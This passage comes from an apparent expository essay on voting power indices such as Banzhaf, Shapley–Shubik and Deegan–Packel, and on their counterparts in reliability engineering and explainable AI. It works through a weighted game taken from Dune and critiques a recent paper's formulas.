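The second example comes from the novel *Dune*. Trainee soldiers do six exercises, and failing them carries penalties of 10, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1 points respectively. A trainee with at least 16 points is killed. This is the weighted game [16; 10, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1]. The first exercise is a vetoer because nobody can reach 16 points without failing it. The last exercise is a dummy. There are 22 winning sets.

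| Exercise | Penalty | Swing count | Banzhaf value in the paper | Value from the paper's formula | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 1.000 | 22/32 = 0.688 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.455 | 10/32 = 0.313 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.273 | 6/32 = 0.188 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.091 | 2/32 = 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.091 | 2/32 = 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 |

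The paper's formula divides each swing count by 2^(n−1), which is 32, but the printed values are the counts divided by 22. They are therefore Coleman's power to prevent action, not the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The index in the last column is still correct because the denominator cancels.

The error probably comes from the paper's verbal description of the Banzhaf measure as the number of sets in which a given element is critical, divided by the number of sets that have any critical element. The first exercise is critical in all 22 winning sets here, so every winning set has a critical element. The error does not show up in the network example, where the formula and the description give the same values because exactly eight dominating sets have a critical point and 2^(n−1) is also eight.

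The Deegan–Packel index ranks exercise 3 (0.222) above exercise 2 (0.167), and Marques-Silva and colleagues call it debatable which ranking is best. But failing exercise 2 instead of exercise 3 always adds two points, so it can never help a trainee survive. Critics of the index had already found this kind of reversal, a failure of local monotonicity, in voting games.

The table lists the names that each field uses.

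| Field | What counts as winning | Word for critical | Word for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold logic, from 1961 | the output is on | no separate word | Chow parameters, which give the swing counts |
| Reliability, from 1968 | the machine works | essential, critical | Birnbaum importance (Penrose–Banzhaf measure) |
| Reliability, from 1975 | the machine works | the failure that causes the breakdown (the pivot) | Barlow–Proschan importance (Shapley–Shubik index, for identical components without repairs) |
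| Boolean functions, from 1985 | the output is 1 | pivotal | influence (Penrose–Banzhaf measure) |
| Knowledge bases, from 2006 | the formulas are inconsistent | a formula whose removal restores consistency | Shapley inconsistency value |
| Databases | the facts produce the answer | counterfactual cause | responsibility, Shapley value of a fact |
| Logic-based explanation | the fixed features guarantee the output | critical | feature importance score |
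| Any monotone property, 2024 | the property holds | critical | measure of importance |

### A guide to the indices for explaining AI

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, offer guidance on choosing an index to explain the output of an AI system. They distinguish between giving credit to single features, to groups of features that always act together, and to the number of features regardless of which ones. They also check which general principles each index satisfies.

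Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper already covered weighted games, in which voters can have unequal voting rights. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices differ only in how they weight swings, as Naudot and colleagues' formulas correctly show. Naudot and colleagues nevertheless introduce the Banzhaf index as a generalisation of the Shapley–Shubik index to voters with unequal voting rights. *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025) also associates the Banzhaf index with unequal voting rights.

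Their index for the number of features also has a predecessor in engineering. It measures how much the average value of a set rises when its size grows from c − 1 to c. In the running example, the share of winning coalitions is 0 for size one, 1/6 for size two, 3/4 for size three and 1 for size four, so the increases are 0, 1/6, 7/12 and 1/4. These are the chances that the pivot arrives first, second, third or fourth. In reverse order, they are the chances that the first, second, third or fourth component failure stops the machine. Francisco Samaniego introduced the reversed list in 1985 as the signature of a system, and Marichal and Mathonet discuss it alongside Barlow–Proschan importance.

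One of the principles, called success, requires at least one feature to get a non-zero score unless every set is worth zero. Naudot and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf and Shapley values satisfy it when the game is monotone. A simpler score, which compares only the full set with the set missing one feature, does not satisfy the principle, because it gives all three features zero in the classifier with x1, x2 and x3.

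Another principle requires the sign of a feature's score to match the effect of removing that feature from the full set. The Banzhaf and Shapley values satisfy this principle if adding a feature always strictly increases the set's value. This result does not apply to voting games with two or more players, because a coalition's value can only be 0 or 1 and so cannot increase every time a player joins.

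### When the property is not monotone

Without monotonicity, adding an element can also turn a winning set into a losing one, so v(S) − v(S without i) can be −1. Naudot and colleagues give an example with three features in which a set has value 1 if it contains one or two of them, and 0 if it contains none or all. Each feature raises the value by 1 when added to the empty set and lowers it by 1 when added to the other two. These effects cancel, so each feature's Banzhaf and Shapley values are zero.

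A zero therefore no longer identifies a dummy. Influence avoids this problem because it counts changes in either direction. Each of the three features is pivotal in half of all cases, so its influence is 1/2. The identity 2ω_i − ω now gives the positive changes minus the negative ones, which is 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 here. The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem still holds because it concerns influence and does not require monotonicity.

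An ordering may also have several elements that change the result, or none, instead of exactly one pivot. Removing members one at a time is no longer enough to show that a winning set is minimal, because removing two might leave a winning set even if removing either one alone does not.

Reliability engineers deal with the problem by counting the two directions separately. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, call a component failure-critical if its failure would make the system fail, and repair-critical if its repair would. In one example, a gas detector should warn the operator, shut down the process and cut the power, and they analyse the case in which the warning works but the other two functions fail. The relays for the shutdown and the power are failure-critical in some states. The warning lamp can only be repair-critical,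 because this failure cannot occur while the lamp is broken.

Andrews and Beeson advise against making such components less reliable and recommend repairing other failed parts first. Their advice depends on how they defined the failure. A leak with no shutdown and no warning would be worse, but they do not count it as a failure, so a broken lamp seems to protect the system.

Redefining a set's value can sometimes restore monotonicity. One classifier in Naudot and colleagues' guide outputs yes when x1 is false and x2 is true, and ignores x3. If a set's value is the classifier's output when the features in the set are true and the others are false, adding x1 can change a yes to a no, and the Banzhaf values of x1, x2 and x3 are −1/2, 1/2 and 0. For an input where x1 is false and x2 is true, a set can instead have value 1 if fixing its features at their actual values guarantees a yes, and 0 otherwise.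 Fixing another feature can never undo a guarantee, so the resulting game is monotone for every classifier. Here the guarantee requires both x1 and x2, so the Banzhaf values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The value for x1 is now positive because fixing x1 at false helps guarantee the yes.
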